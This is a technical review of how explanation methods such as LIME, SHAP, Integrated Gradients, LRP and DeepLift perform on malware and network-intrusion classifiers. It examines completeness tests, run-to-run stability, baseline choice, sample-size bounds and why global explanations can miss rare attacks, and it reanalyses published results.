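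The paper contradicts itself on Drebin+. The share of benign apps that pass the floor is 24.2% in the table, 32.6% in the text beside it and 31% in the main text. The average share of incomplete explanations is 33.15% in the table and 29% in the text. Two of these figures are leftovers. The 32.6% and the 29%, along with a figure of 2.8% for benign DAMD apps, come from the preprint, where the floor was 20 copies out of 500, or 4%. In his 2024 dissertation, Warnecke replaces them with 24.2%, 33% and 5.9%, which match the table. (The four systems' percentages actually average 33.1%.)

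The 31% is harder to dismiss, and it still appears in one sentence of the dissertation. Neither version gives the number of malicious apps used for Drebin+. The classifier's reported accuracy, precision and recall are compatible only if about 13% of the test apps were malicious. At that share, 24.2% gives the reported total of 66.3%, while 31% would give about 60%. The preprint's Drebin+ row also adds up only at 13%. However, the original Drebin collection has 5,560 malicious apps among its 129,013, or 4.3%. If the experiment used all of them, 31% gives a total of 66% and 24.2% gives 73%. The 24.2% fits the study's other numbers better, but the total for Drebin+ could be several points off.

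The two versions also show how much the results depend on the set-up. Raising the floor from 4% to 5% should let fewer inputs pass, and fewer benign Drebin+ apps did pass. But the share of benign DAMD apps that pass rose from 2.8% to 5.9%. A stricter floor can't explain that rise, so the copies or the way of making them must have changed as well.

These percentages are the shares of inputs with few opposite-class copies, not the shares with empty explanations. Having few such copies is only a warning sign, since an input just below the floor may still get a usable explanation. The floor also misses the reverse problem, where almost no copies keep the original label. If a classifier labels an app malicious only when ten features are all present, nearly every copy will be classified as benign. The app easily clears the floor, but the fit again has little to compare.

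The failures are overwhelmingly on benign verdicts. For malicious verdicts, at least 94.8% of samples pass in every system, so the failures matter less to an analyst who only investigates alerts. They matter more to a designer who wants to know why the classifier missed an attack, because a missed attack also has a benign verdict. A rare attack may get that verdict because it lacks the features the classifier looks for, in which case switching off the features it does have won't reveal the reason.

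### The same input, a different top ten

Black-box methods can also give a different explanation each time they run. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and compared the sets $T_i$ and $T_j$ of the $k$ top-ranked features from two runs:

$$IS(i, j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

A value of 1 means the top features are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The comparison covers the top 10 features, or the top 50 for DAMD because its inputs are long.

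| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.391 | 0.431 | 0.310 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.454 | 0.340 | 0.320 |
| DAMD | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.411 | 0.405 | 0.477 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP score 1.000 throughout because they involve no random step. No value for the other methods reaches 0.5. On DAMD, two LIME explanations of the same app share on average fewer than one of their top 50 instructions. The dissertation's numbers for these methods differ somewhat, such as 0.007 for SHAP on DAMD, but are also all below 0.5.

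Even when the overlap between runs is only 0.5, the features that matter may be stable. In the toy case with five sufficient features and 500 copies, those five usually rank highest in every run, and harmless features fill the other five places in the top ten by chance, so the overlap is about one half. This doesn't apply to the DAMD results, where practically nothing repeats.

Most of the incomplete explanations were probably noise, like LEMNA's explanation of the digit 1, rather than rows of zeros. A row of zeros normally produces the same ranking each time, since programs tend to put equal values in the same order. If the two thirds of Drebin+ apps below the floor had all received zeros, the average overlap would have been at least 0.66, but it was between 0.31 and 0.43. This inference fails if the team broke ties at random or ran the two tests on different apps.

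On CICIDS-2017, *Extending XReason* (2025) found that SHAP gave identical scores and rankings on two runs, the opposite of the 2020 result. Either an exact version of SHAP or a fixed random seed would produce this. The study also compared SHAP and LIME rankings with those of a formal method that finds a minimal set of features responsible for each prediction. The average rank correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Identical results across runs aren't evidence that SHAP is right, but the low correlation doesn't prove it wrong either, because an input can have several such minimal sets.

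In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. In six of them, standard LIME returned the same top features on every run. They then changed how LIME makes its altered copies of the input, so that each copy obeys a set of rules for network traffic (for example, that a mean lies between the minimum and the maximum). In the same six settings, the overlap between top features fell to between 0.39 and 0.86 (mean 0.575). This shows that perfect overlap can depend on how LIME makes its copies, but the new version changes both the sampling and the repair of invalid copies, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

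Outside security, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated SHAP runs on the same input could disagree substantially about the top-ranked features, even for a high-confidence credit decision. Measures based on attribution size can hide this disagreement. Replacing SHAP's reference data with a few cluster centres reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data.

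The quality of LIME's fit isn't a reliable warning either. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after sorting numerical features into bins. The attributions changed, but the share of variation that LIME's linear function accounted for stayed essentially constant, so an analyst who checked only the fit would have missed the change.

### Are white-box methods complete by definition?

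White-box methods make no random copies, so they avoid the shortage of contrasting copies. The preprint therefore marks all of them as complete and leaves them out of the completeness test, while the dissertation claims completeness only for "most" of them. Arreche and Abdallah also consider white-box methods complete in general, although some attack classes did not fully pass their own class-change test. They attribute this to perturbations that were too small.

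Integrated Gradients can return an empty explanation because its formula multiplies the derivatives collected along the path by $x_i - x_i'$, the difference between a feature's value in the input and in the baseline. If the two values are equal, the attribution is 0, however sensitive the classifier is to that feature. An input of zeros therefore gets only zero attributions from a baseline of zeros, and an empty file may well produce such an input. The attributions correctly sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the input and the baseline, which is 0, but an analyst still can't learn from them why the classifier labeled the empty file benign.

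An explanation can be empty even when the input is not. Take the toy classifier $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, which classifies an app as malicious only if it may send text messages ($x_1$) and also contacts an unknown server ($x_2$). An app that may send messages but contacts no unknown server is $(1, 0)$, and its score is 0. The obvious reason for the benign verdict is that the second feature is missing, but Integrated Gradients gives that feature 0 because its value equals the baseline. The first feature also gets 0, because $x_2$ stays at 0 along the whole path and changing $x_1$ therefore has no effect on the score. With both features at 0, the explanation is empty.

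With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients never assigns importance to the absence of a feature. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the same effect in images, where the method mostly fails to highlight dark objects because their pixels are close to 0. In network traffic, the same problem could affect a slow attack that stands out by its low packet rate. If the data are scaled so that the lowest rate in the training set is 0 and the highest is 1, the attribution for a rate of 0.01 is only a hundredth of the average derivative along the path. The packet rate would then probably rank below features with large values, even though it is what distinguishes the attack.

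In network traffic, a zero can also be a real measurement, such as zero failed logins. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that any baseline creates this ambiguity between a feature that happens to have the baseline value and a missing one. It also notes that LRP can be read as implicitly using a baseline of zeros.

That makes one result in the preprint puzzling. For an image of the digit 7, LRP marks the blank space under the top bar as important, because filling it in could turn the 7 into a 9. LEMNA can't mark this space, since it only switches pixels off. But LRP passes relevance back in proportion to what each input contributed, and a pixel of value 0 contributes nothing. LRP could mark the blank space only if the network received blank pixels as a nonzero number, as is common when images are scaled. If so, the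 same method might mark an absence as important in one encoding of the data but not in another.

### Saturated gradients

Plain gradients fail in a different case, where the classifier's output is flat. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) calls this saturation and notes that the gradient can be close to 0 for features the model depends on heavily.

Part of the cause is the last step of the network. Many networks compute a raw score $z$ and turn it into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to any feature is the derivative of $z$ multiplied by $p(1 - p)$. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. It shrinks every feature's derivative equally, so the ranking of features stays the same at first. But at a raw score of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1, so the factor and the whole attribution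 become 0. Explaining $z$ instead of $p$ avoids this.

Rescaling the output doesn't help when the flat region lies deeper in the network. The classifier $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ needs only one of its two features, so it stays flat for an app with both, however one scales its output. The table compares three methods on this app and on the app that lacks the server connection. Each pair gives the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

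| Classifier and app | LIME | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features, app has only $x_1$ | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Needs one feature, app has both | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Gradients identifies the missing server connection, which the other two methods don't, but it fails on the app that they explain correctly. In the first row, the black-box method and one of the white-box methods both fail, so access to the network's parameters doesn't alone determine which inputs a method can explain.

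Integrated Gradients normally avoids saturation because its path starts at the baseline $x'$, before the score has risen. But programs evaluate the derivative at only a limited number of points on that path. Suppose an app has 100 features and any one of them is enough for the maximum score, so $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + \cdots + x_{100})$. The score reaches its maximum after the first hundredth of the path. A program with 64 steps that starts 1/64 of the way along evaluates only the flat part, so it returns 0 for every feature instead of the exact 0.01. With 256 steps, the attributions add up to 0.78 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for sufficiently small intervals. This kind of error is easy to catch because the attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a check that has no counterpart in LIME or LEMNA.

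### What better settings can and cannot repair

Much of this depends on the method's settings, and better settings prevent some failures. The 2020 experiment counts labels, but LIME can also fit the classifier's scores. Suppose a benign app has a malware score of 0.03, and removing one permission lowers it to 0.01. Every copy keeps the label "benign", but the change in score shows that the permission counted towards "malicious". A version of LIME fitted to scores could explain some of the inputs that fall below the 5% floor. It is unclear how many, because Warnecke and colleagues report only the labels.

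Scores don't help where removing features leaves them unchanged. In the toy case with $k$ sufficient features, the score stays at 1 until all $k$ are removed. A single decision tree has the same problem, because its output changes only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds. Even with scores, the fit can't show which features would have made a benign app look malicious, because no copy has a feature that the original lacks.

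More copies help with redundant evidence, up to a point. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* used 5,000 copies for LIME. Compared with 500, that allows about three more sufficient features at the same ratio of signal to error. Running time depends heavily on the method. With 500 copies, LIME took 31 milliseconds per Drebin+ app and LEMNA took 4.6 seconds. On DAMD, LEMNA took more than 11 minutes per app on average. These times exclude making the copies and classifying them.

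A method can also replace features with values from other inputs instead of zeros. If copies of a benign app take some values from malicious apps, they can gain suspicious features, and the fitted model can give weight to the absence of those features in the original. But a feature still gets no weight if its replacement value is the same as the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of SHAP on an image region that already has the mean colour used to represent "missing", so switching it on or off has no effect.

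Integrated Gradients explanations also depend on the choice of baseline. For the app $(1, 0)$ and the classifier that needs both features, using a malicious app $(1, 1)$ as the baseline gives the missing server connection an attribution of −1 and the text-message permission 0. This correctly shows that the app scores lower than the malicious one because it contacts no unknown server. The permission gets 0 because both apps have it. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes this as blindness to the information that input and baseline share. It also objects to a baseline of zeros because some features can never take the value 0.

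Security teams have several alternatives, and none works for every input:

- An average input is *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)'s example of a baseline that lies near the real data but can still be highly atypical.
- Random noise gives more sensitive attributions on images, but the SmoothTaylor paper considers it no more meaningful than zeros, because noise is itself an outlier that the network has never seen.
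- A counterfactual baseline differs from the input only in the features that cause the verdict. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that all the credit then goes to those features. The catch is that one must already know the causes to build a perfect one.

The usual advice on choosing a baseline can lead to empty explanations for benign inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal, which for a malware detector means an input the classifier considers harmless. A benign app also scores near zero, so its attributions, which sum to the difference between the two scores, must add up to almost nothing. They can still be informative if large positive and negative values cancel out, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

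Switching to a more realistic baseline can also make an explanation less faithful. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the zero baseline with a real training example close to the classifier's decision threshold. They measured faithfulness by replacing top-ranked features with their mean values and correlating the attributions with the effect on the output. Averaged over four datasets, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for Integrated Gradients but rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.54, for DeepLift. Mean values aren't a neutral way to remove a feature either, so the drop doesn't prove that the zero baseline was better.

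A method that uses a single baseline gives an empty explanation for at least one input, the baseline itself. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes a variant called expected gradients, which averages the attributions over many baselines, so no input equals all of them. The averaged explanation can still miss a reason for the verdict, because a feature that supports the verdict relative to one baseline and opposes it relative to another can end up with an attribution near 0.

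## How is coverage measured, and what do the tests find for rare attacks?

An explanation that lists the wrong features looks like any other, so measuring coverage requires testing each explanation individually. Arreche and Abdallah use their class-change test for this and report the results separately for each attack class, including the rare ones.

### Altering features until the class changes

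The test works on features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It runs as follows:

1. Split the flows by class and take a batch from each class.
2. Explain the classifier's prediction for one flow and rank the features.
3. Move the top feature through the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and get a new prediction at each value.
4. If any prediction differs from the original one, stop and count the explanation as valid.
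5. Otherwise set the feature to $|v - 1|$, where $v$ is its original value, leave it there and repeat step 3 with the next feature, up to the $k$-th.

The score for a batch is then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{flows whose class changed}}{\text{flows in the batch}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels a flow "port scan", and the explanation ranks the number of recent connections (0.9) above the rate of rejected connections (0.8). The test varies the number of connections first. If the label stays "port scan" at all eleven values, the test sets that feature to 0.1 and varies the rejection rate. If the label changes to "normal" when the rate reaches 0.3, the explanation passes.

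Arreche and Abdallah call this score "global completeness", which is easy to misread because the score is a pass rate over many local explanations, each with its own ranking. The test never uses the global explanation, so that explanation could leave out every feature that matters for infiltration attacks without affecting the score.

They also state the strict standard themselves, that one invalid explanation is enough to disqualify a method as complete.

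### What the 2025 study found

For each class, Arreche and Abdallah tested a batch of 100 flows with DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and LRP. They altered only the top two features because repeated calls to the software library behind Integrated Gradients and LRP used so much memory that it often crashed. The table gives the percentage of flows that passed. The shares come from the full version of CICIDS-2017 and the training set of NSL-KDD.

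| Dataset and class | Share of data | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017: normal | 84.442% | 87% | 40% | 81% |
| CICIDS-2017: denial of service | 9.104% | 43% | 83% | 97% |
| CICIDS-2017: port scan | 5.726% | 98% | 31% | 0% |
| CICIDS-2017: brute force | 0.498% | 100% | 31% | 81% |
| CICIDS-2017: web attack | 0.157% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| CICIDS-2017: botnet | 0.071% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
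| CICIDS-2017: infiltration | 0.001% | 98% | 3% | 0% |
| NSL-KDD: normal | 53.4% | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| NSL-KDD: denial of service | 36.4% | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| NSL-KDD: probe | 9.3% | 12% | 16% | 24% |
| NSL-KDD: remote-to-local | 0.79% | 30% | 34% | 33% |
| NSL-KDD: user-to-root | 0.04% | 13% | 46% | 20% |

The third dataset, RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, contains 31.4 million flows of recorded live traffic, with 29 features and only three classes. LRP passed for 96% of normal flows, 99% of denial-of-service flows and 100% of port scans. For the same classes, the rates were 90%, 84% and 95% for Integrated Gradients and 0%, 24% and 0% for DeepLift.

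Those DeepLift figures conflict with other parts of the same paper. Arreche and Abdallah count DeepLift among the best methods on this dataset when they describe how quickly flows changed class, and their summary credits it with good completeness there. Either the summary is wrong or the percentages showing that DeepLift failed on every normal flow and every port scan are.

By the strict standard, no method is complete on any of the three datasets. Of the 45 combinations of method and class, three scored 100% and five scored 0%.

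*E-XAI* (Arreche, Guntur and Roberts, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, ran the same kind of evaluation on SHAP and LIME, with the same three datasets and seven types of classifier. Arreche and Abdallah compare the two sets of results in words rather than numbers. On NSL-KDD, LIME came last and SHAP did best or tied for best on every class, so SHAP must have passed the test for at least 46% of user-to-root attacks and 22% of denial-of-service flows. On CICIDS-2017, SHAP matched or beat the white-box methods on normal traffic, brute force and botnets. DeepLift matched or beat SHAP on port scans, web attacks, brute force and infiltration, and LIME was again the weakest overall.

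The two studies' results are not directly comparable. The 2024 study altered the top five features, so each flow had up to 55 chances to change class, compared with 22 in the 2025 study. This favours SHAP and LIME. The classifiers also differed, and predictions may change more easily with some types than with others.

### Does rarity predict failure?

Rare attacks did not consistently have lower pass rates, as they would if they were generally harder to explain. For Integrated Gradients on CICIDS-2017, the correlation between the seven classes' ranks by size and by pass rate is 0.85, where 1 would mean that a larger class always had a higher pass rate. On NSL-KDD, the correlation for the same method is −0.90, so rarer classes tended to have higher pass rates. The correlation for LRP also changes from positive to negative, but is weaker (0.60 and −0.40). For DeepLift, it is slightly negative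 on both datasets (−0.31 and −0.20).

These correlations are rough because one dataset has only seven classes and the other has five. Even so, they don't support a general rule that rare inputs get worse explanations, because the pattern doesn't hold across datasets. The method and the dataset matter more than rarity. In NSL-KDD's training data, user-to-root attacks are about 900 times rarer than denial-of-service attacks, yet Integrated Gradients passed the test for 46% of user-to-root attacks and only 3% of denial-of-service attacks.

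Infiltration, the rarest class, makes up 0.001% of the 2,775,364 flows. Allowing for rounding, that is between 14 and 41 flows, and the cleaned version of the dataset has 36. That is too few for a batch of 100 distinct infiltration flows, so the batch must have contained repeats or artificial flows, or been smaller than stated.

Repeated flows seem the most likely explanation. Without repeats, a batch of 41 flows or fewer could produce both 98% and 3% only if it contained exactly 40. If someone drew 100 flows with repetition from a pool of 36, each would appear two or three times on average. DeepLift's 98% could then mean that a single flow failed, and Integrated Gradients' 3% that a single flow passed. The two methods would still differ, but the comparison would rest on about a third as many distinct flows as the percentages suggest.

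It is less clear whether there were enough user-to-root attacks for a batch of 100. Arreche and Abdallah tested on NSL-KDD's separate test set, and sources disagree on whether it has 67 or 200 of these attacks. If it has 67, the batch would again have needed repeats or flows from the training set, because LRP's 20% can't be a share of 67 flows. Cleaning the dataset removes most of its web attacks, so 100 chosen at random may include many near copies.

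The class in each row may also differ from the class the method explained. The test compares each new prediction with the original prediction, not the true class, and its steps don't filter out misclassified flows. With all features intact, the CICIDS-2017 network had an accuracy of about 0.85. If the test data kept the dataset's proportions, a program that labelled every flow "normal" would have scored 0.84. The network may therefore have labelled many of the rare attacks "normal", and the rows for infiltration and botnets may largely reflect explanations of "normal" predictions. Separate pass rates for detected and missed attacks would remove this ambiguity.

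### A correct explanation can fail

A classifier might add up ten equally weighted features and predict "attack" if the sum is at least 5. For a flow with all ten features at 1, the correct attribution gives every feature the same score. The test then sets any two features to 0. The sum falls to 8 and the prediction stays "attack", so the correct explanation fails the test.

Altering five features, as in the 2024 study, brings the sum to exactly 5, and the explanation still fails because the class changes only when six are altered. In a flow with only five features at 1, setting any one of them to 0 changes the class, so the same method passes on the same classifier. The difference is that the second flow is closer to the classifier's threshold. The test is therefore harder to pass for clear-cut decisions, where the evidence is abundant, than for borderline ones.

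Step 5 is meant to handle redundant evidence by keeping the first feature altered while the second one changes. This works when the first feature's original value is near 0 or 1. If the value is 0.5, however, $|0.5 - 1|$ is also 0.5, so the feature returns to its original value. Suppose a classifier predicts "attack" if either of two features is at least 0.4, and both are at 0.5. An explanation that lists exactly those two features fails because the test restores the first before it alters the second.

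Network features also overlap heavily. The main features that Arreche and Abdallah list for CICIDS-2017 include both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. Changing one without the other describes traffic that can't exist. If the model uses both, the unchanged feature may keep the prediction from changing. The steps of 0.1 cause a similar problem with yes-or-no features, such as whether a login succeeded, which can't have a value of 0.3 in real traffic.

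### A random ranking can pass

If a classifier predicts "normal" only when every feature lies between 0.1 and 0.9, moving any feature of a normal flow to 0 or 1 changes the class. Every feature ranking therefore passes the test, even a random one.

Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. If $m$ of a flow's $d$ features can each change the class when altered alone, a random choice of $k$ features includes at least one of them with probability

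$$1 - \binom{d-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}$$

For CICIDS-2017, $d$ is 78 and the study used $k = 2$. If only one feature can change the class, a random ranking passes 2.6% of the time. If half of them can, it passes 75% of the time, and if 67 can, it passes 98% of the time. A 98% pass rate is therefore impressive only if far fewer features can change the class. Integrated Gradients and LRP pass between 0% and 3% of the time on web attacks and infiltration, which is about what a random ranking would score if a single feature could change the class.

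This can be corrected by repeating the test on the same flows with the features in random order and the same number of alterations. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much the explanation contributed. A search over all pairs of features would give the highest pass rate that any ranking could reach. With 78 features there are 3,003 pairs, so trying 11 values for each feature would take 363,363 predictions per flow, which is feasible for a small network. If no pair changes a flow's class, a failure on that flow is not evidence against the explanation.

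Without these controls, it is hard to tell whether an attack changes class because the explanation is good or because the classifier is fragile. Arreche and Abdallah observe that attacks in RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 changed class after smaller alterations than attacks in the other datasets, and they take this as a sign of better explanations. It could equally mean that the network trained on this dataset changes its predictions more easily. Altering two features also changes a larger share of the input when there are 29 features than when there are 78.

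The methods can serve as rough controls for one another. DeepLift passed on every web attack, while Integrated Gradients and LRP passed on only 2%. If the network were so fragile that any ranking of features would pass, the other two methods should have passed too. So DeepLift seems to find features that can change the class.

The methods may have explained different networks. The library for Integrated Gradients and LRP can't process a network that ends in softmax, the usual last step that turns scores into probabilities. Arreche and Abdallah suspect that leaving this step out affected accuracy and lowered the completeness scores. DeepLift came from a different library. If its network was trained with softmax and the others' was trained without it, part of the gap between the methods comes from the difference in networks.

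### Are the failures the model's fault?

Arreche and Abdallah already consider white-box methods complete, so they ran the test only for comparison with the 2024 study. They think an invalid explanation from a white-box method points to a problem in the model, and they attribute the low scores to altering too few features.

Altering more features could only raise the scores, because the test stops at the first change of class and every flow that passes with two features also passes with five. The two-feature limit may well explain the low scores for denial-of-service attacks in NSL-KDD, where no method got beyond 22%. It doesn't explain the results for port scans in CICIDS-2017, where Integrated Gradients changed the class of 31% with two features and LRP changed none. The results were reversed for botnets, with 47% for LRP and 0% for Integrated Gradients. If both methods explained the same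 flows, two features were often enough to change the class, but each method sometimes failed to rank those features at the top.

The same pairs of results are hard to attribute to a defect in the model. Integrated Gradients and LRP came from the same library and had the same restriction on softmax, so they were presumably applied to the same network. A defect in that network might lower both scores, but it can't easily explain why one method fails on every botnet flow and the other on every port scan.

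The claim that white-box methods outperform black-box ones on completeness is also weak. In the paper's own summary by dataset, the white-box methods do better on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, the black-box methods do better on NSL-KDD, and the two tie on CICIDS-2017. A tie would be respectable given that the white-box methods had only two features, but it is not evidence that they are complete for every input.

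If high pass rates count in favour of the claim that completeness is a default, and low pass rates count against the model or the settings, then no test result could count against the claim. Arreche and Abdallah are more cautious in their practical advice. They advise against using any of the three methods in production yet and recommend validating the completeness of the explanations first.

The low scores don't prove that a method's attributions are unfaithful either. The ten-feature classifier shows that a method can give faithful attributions and still fail the test. But the results do show that labeling a method "white-box" can't replace testing it.

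### A different test under the same name

*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) measures the completeness of SHAP and LIME differently, using DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier change its prediction. An explanation passes if DeepFool altered at least one of its top features. The experiments cover four types of classifier and three collections of traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats.

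For an input $x$, DeepFool returns a list of changes $\delta$, one per feature. The test applies a fraction $\alpha$ of those changes, in steps of 0.1, and records the set $P_{x,\alpha}$ of features that differ from the original. With $F_k(x)$ for the top $k$ features of the explanation and $N$ for the number of inputs, the score is

$$\text{COMP}_k(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl(F_k(x_i) \cap P_{x_i,\alpha} \neq \varnothing\bigr)$$

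The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the two sets share a feature and 0 if they don't.

On 100 samples per dataset, SHAP's top features increasingly overlapped with the altered ones as $\alpha$ grew, while LIME's rarely did. The study concludes that SHAP is better at finding the features that drive the prediction.

The definition doesn't quite fit that result. Every fraction above 0 changes the same features, only by different amounts, so the score should jump once and then stay flat. The rising curves imply that a feature had to change by some minimum amount before it counted. The scores depend on that minimum, which the definition doesn't include.

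The results also depend on how many features the dataset has. The formula for random rankings also applies here, with $m$ as the number of features DeepFool alters. If DeepFool alters five features and the explanation lists five, a random list would pass 83% of the time in BoT-IoT, which has 19 features, and 20% of the time in N-BaIoT, which has 115. The number of features matters less when comparing SHAP with LIME, since both face the same odds on any one dataset. LIME's poor overlap on BoT-IoT is more striking if a random list would usually pass there.

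The two tests called "completeness" give opposite results for the ten-feature classifier. Starting from a flow with every feature at 1, the smallest change that gets the sum below 5 lowers each feature by slightly more than half. Any explanation therefore overlaps with the altered features and passes one test, whether or not its ranking is right. Any explanation also fails the class-change test with two features, even if its ranking is right.

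The 2026 study adds little on rare attacks because it reports curves for whole datasets, not percentages for each class, and it balanced the classes before training. Balancing means that rare attacks are no longer rare in the training data, although it can't add variety that the original data lack.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort real alerts from a university's security centre into "important" and "irrelevant". They scored four explanation methods on faithfulness, complexity, robustness and reliability, without using class changes. For reliability, they compared the explanations with five features that the centre's analysts consider decisive, such as how often a detection rule fires per day. DeepLIFT did best on all four criteria, ahead of Integrated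 Gradients, SHAP and LIME.

That agrees with DeepLift's results on CICIDS-2017, though not with those on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021. But agreement with analysts can mislead on unusual inputs, because an alert may be important for a reason that isn't on the analysts' list. Kalakoti and colleagues also balanced their data to 10,000 alerts per class. Their dataset does mark each group of alerts as typical or as an outlier, so researchers studying coverage could score explanations of the outliers separately.

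### How much can 100 flows show?

Even a perfect test would leave the problem of sample size. Suppose a method fails on a share $p$ of all flows in a class. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ randomly chosen flows is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 100$ the bound is 3%, so DeepLift's perfect score on 100 web attacks is compatible with a failure rate of one in 34. This bound applies to one class at a time. If a method passed on all 100 flows in each of seven classes, the bound that holds for all seven together would be about 5%.

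DeepLift had two failures in 100 on infiltration, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. If the batch contained only 36 distinct flows and one of them failed, the rate could be as high as 12.5%. If the 100 user-to-root attacks were distinct, the same calculation gives plausible ranges of roughly 36% to 56% for Integrated Gradients, 13% to 29% for LRP and 7% to 21% for DeepLift. Integrated Gradients is clearly ahead on this test, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

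A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 flows without a failure. The cleaned CICIDS-2017 has too few botnet flows, web attacks and infiltration flows to reach that bound for any of these classes. Copying the flows doesn't help, since a method without a random step gives the same explanation for every copy. Artificial flows would allow more tests, but the result would hold for the process that generated them.

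These bounds hold only for random draws from the same source, which for CICIDS-2017 is a simulation from 2017. If a method fails on 3% of flows, even an attacker who tries 76 variants at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one that it can't explain. The numbers in the table don't rule out a failure rate as high as 100% on flows that an attacker picks deliberately.

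## How do local and global explanations differ in what they show of rare inputs?

A global explanation summarizes what a classifier generally relies on, since a designer can't read a separate attribution for each of 2.8 million flows. Researchers usually build one by averaging attributions, showing a few representative inputs, or training a simpler model to imitate the classifier, but all three methods can leave out rare attacks.

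### Averaging attributions

If $r_i(x_j)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ on input $x_j$, the feature's global score over $n$ inputs is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_i(x_j)$$

Summing instead of averaging gives the same ranking.

Suppose a class makes up 0.1% of traffic, and one feature has an attribution of 0.8 on every flow in that class and 0 on all others. Its average attribution over all flows is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. A feature with an attribution of 0.01 on every flow averages 0.01 and ranks higher, although it hardly affects any single decision. The first feature would match that average only if its class made up 1.25% of traffic. In CICIDS-2017, brute force, web attacks, botnets and infiltration each make up less than that, so the most important feature for each of these four classes, out of six attack classes, could be missing from the top of the ranking.

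Global explanations can also lose information when positive and negative attributions cancel. Arreche and Abdallah allow this by adding up the raw scores for Integrated Gradients and LRP. If a feature had an attribution of 0.8 on one flow in a thousand and −0.001 on all the others, its average would be about −0.0002. Strong evidence for a rare attack would then look like weak evidence against the classifier's decisions. For DeepLift, they take the ranking from a SHAP summary plot, which normally averages absolute values. That prevents cancellation, but a feature with an attribution of 0.8 on one flow in a thousand and zero on the rest still averages only 0.0008.

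### Picking representative cases

SP-LIME, a companion to LIME, shows the user a handful of local explanations instead of an average. It explains a pool of inputs with LIME, keeping only a few features per explanation, and gives each feature an overall importance:

$$I_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |r_i(x_j)|}$$

It then picks a fixed number of inputs to maximize the total importance of the features in their explanations, counting each feature only once.

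This represents rare inputs better than averaging does. In a pool of 10,000 flows with 10 from the rare class, the 0.8 feature has a total of 8 and the 0.01 feature a total of 100. The square root reduces that gap from a factor of 12.5 to a factor of 3.5. Once the first few picks have covered the common features, a rare flow that adds a new one may be the best remaining choice. But a slow port scan that differs from a fast one only in the value of the same feature adds nothing new, so SP-LIME can leave it out no matter how many flows it is allowed to pick.

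The rare flow also has to be in the pool. If someone draws 1,000 inputs at random, the chance of missing a class with share $p$ is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

A random sample of 1,000 flows has a 37% chance of containing none from a class that makes up 0.1% of the data. With the class shares of CICIDS-2017, the chance of missing the class is 49% for botnets and 99% for infiltration. A 95% chance of drawing at least one flow takes about 3,000 draws for the 0.1% class and about 230,000 for infiltration, if 36 of the 2.8 million flows are infiltration. The same arithmetic applies to an average computed from a random sample or a surrogate model trained on one.

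### Imitating the classifier with a tree

A surrogate is a readable model trained to reproduce a classifier's outputs. Trustee, a network security tool, trains a decision tree as the surrogate and reports its fidelity, which is how well the tree matches the classifier.

A decision tree can agree with the classifier on nearly all inputs and still miss a rare class. For example, if the tree ignores a class that makes up 0.1% of inputs but copies the classifier on all the others, the two agree on 99.9% of inputs.

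Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, measure fidelity with R-squared instead, which compares the tree's errors with the errors of always guessing the classifier's average output:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (f(x_j) - g(x_j))^2}{\sum_j (f(x_j) - \bar{f})^2}$$

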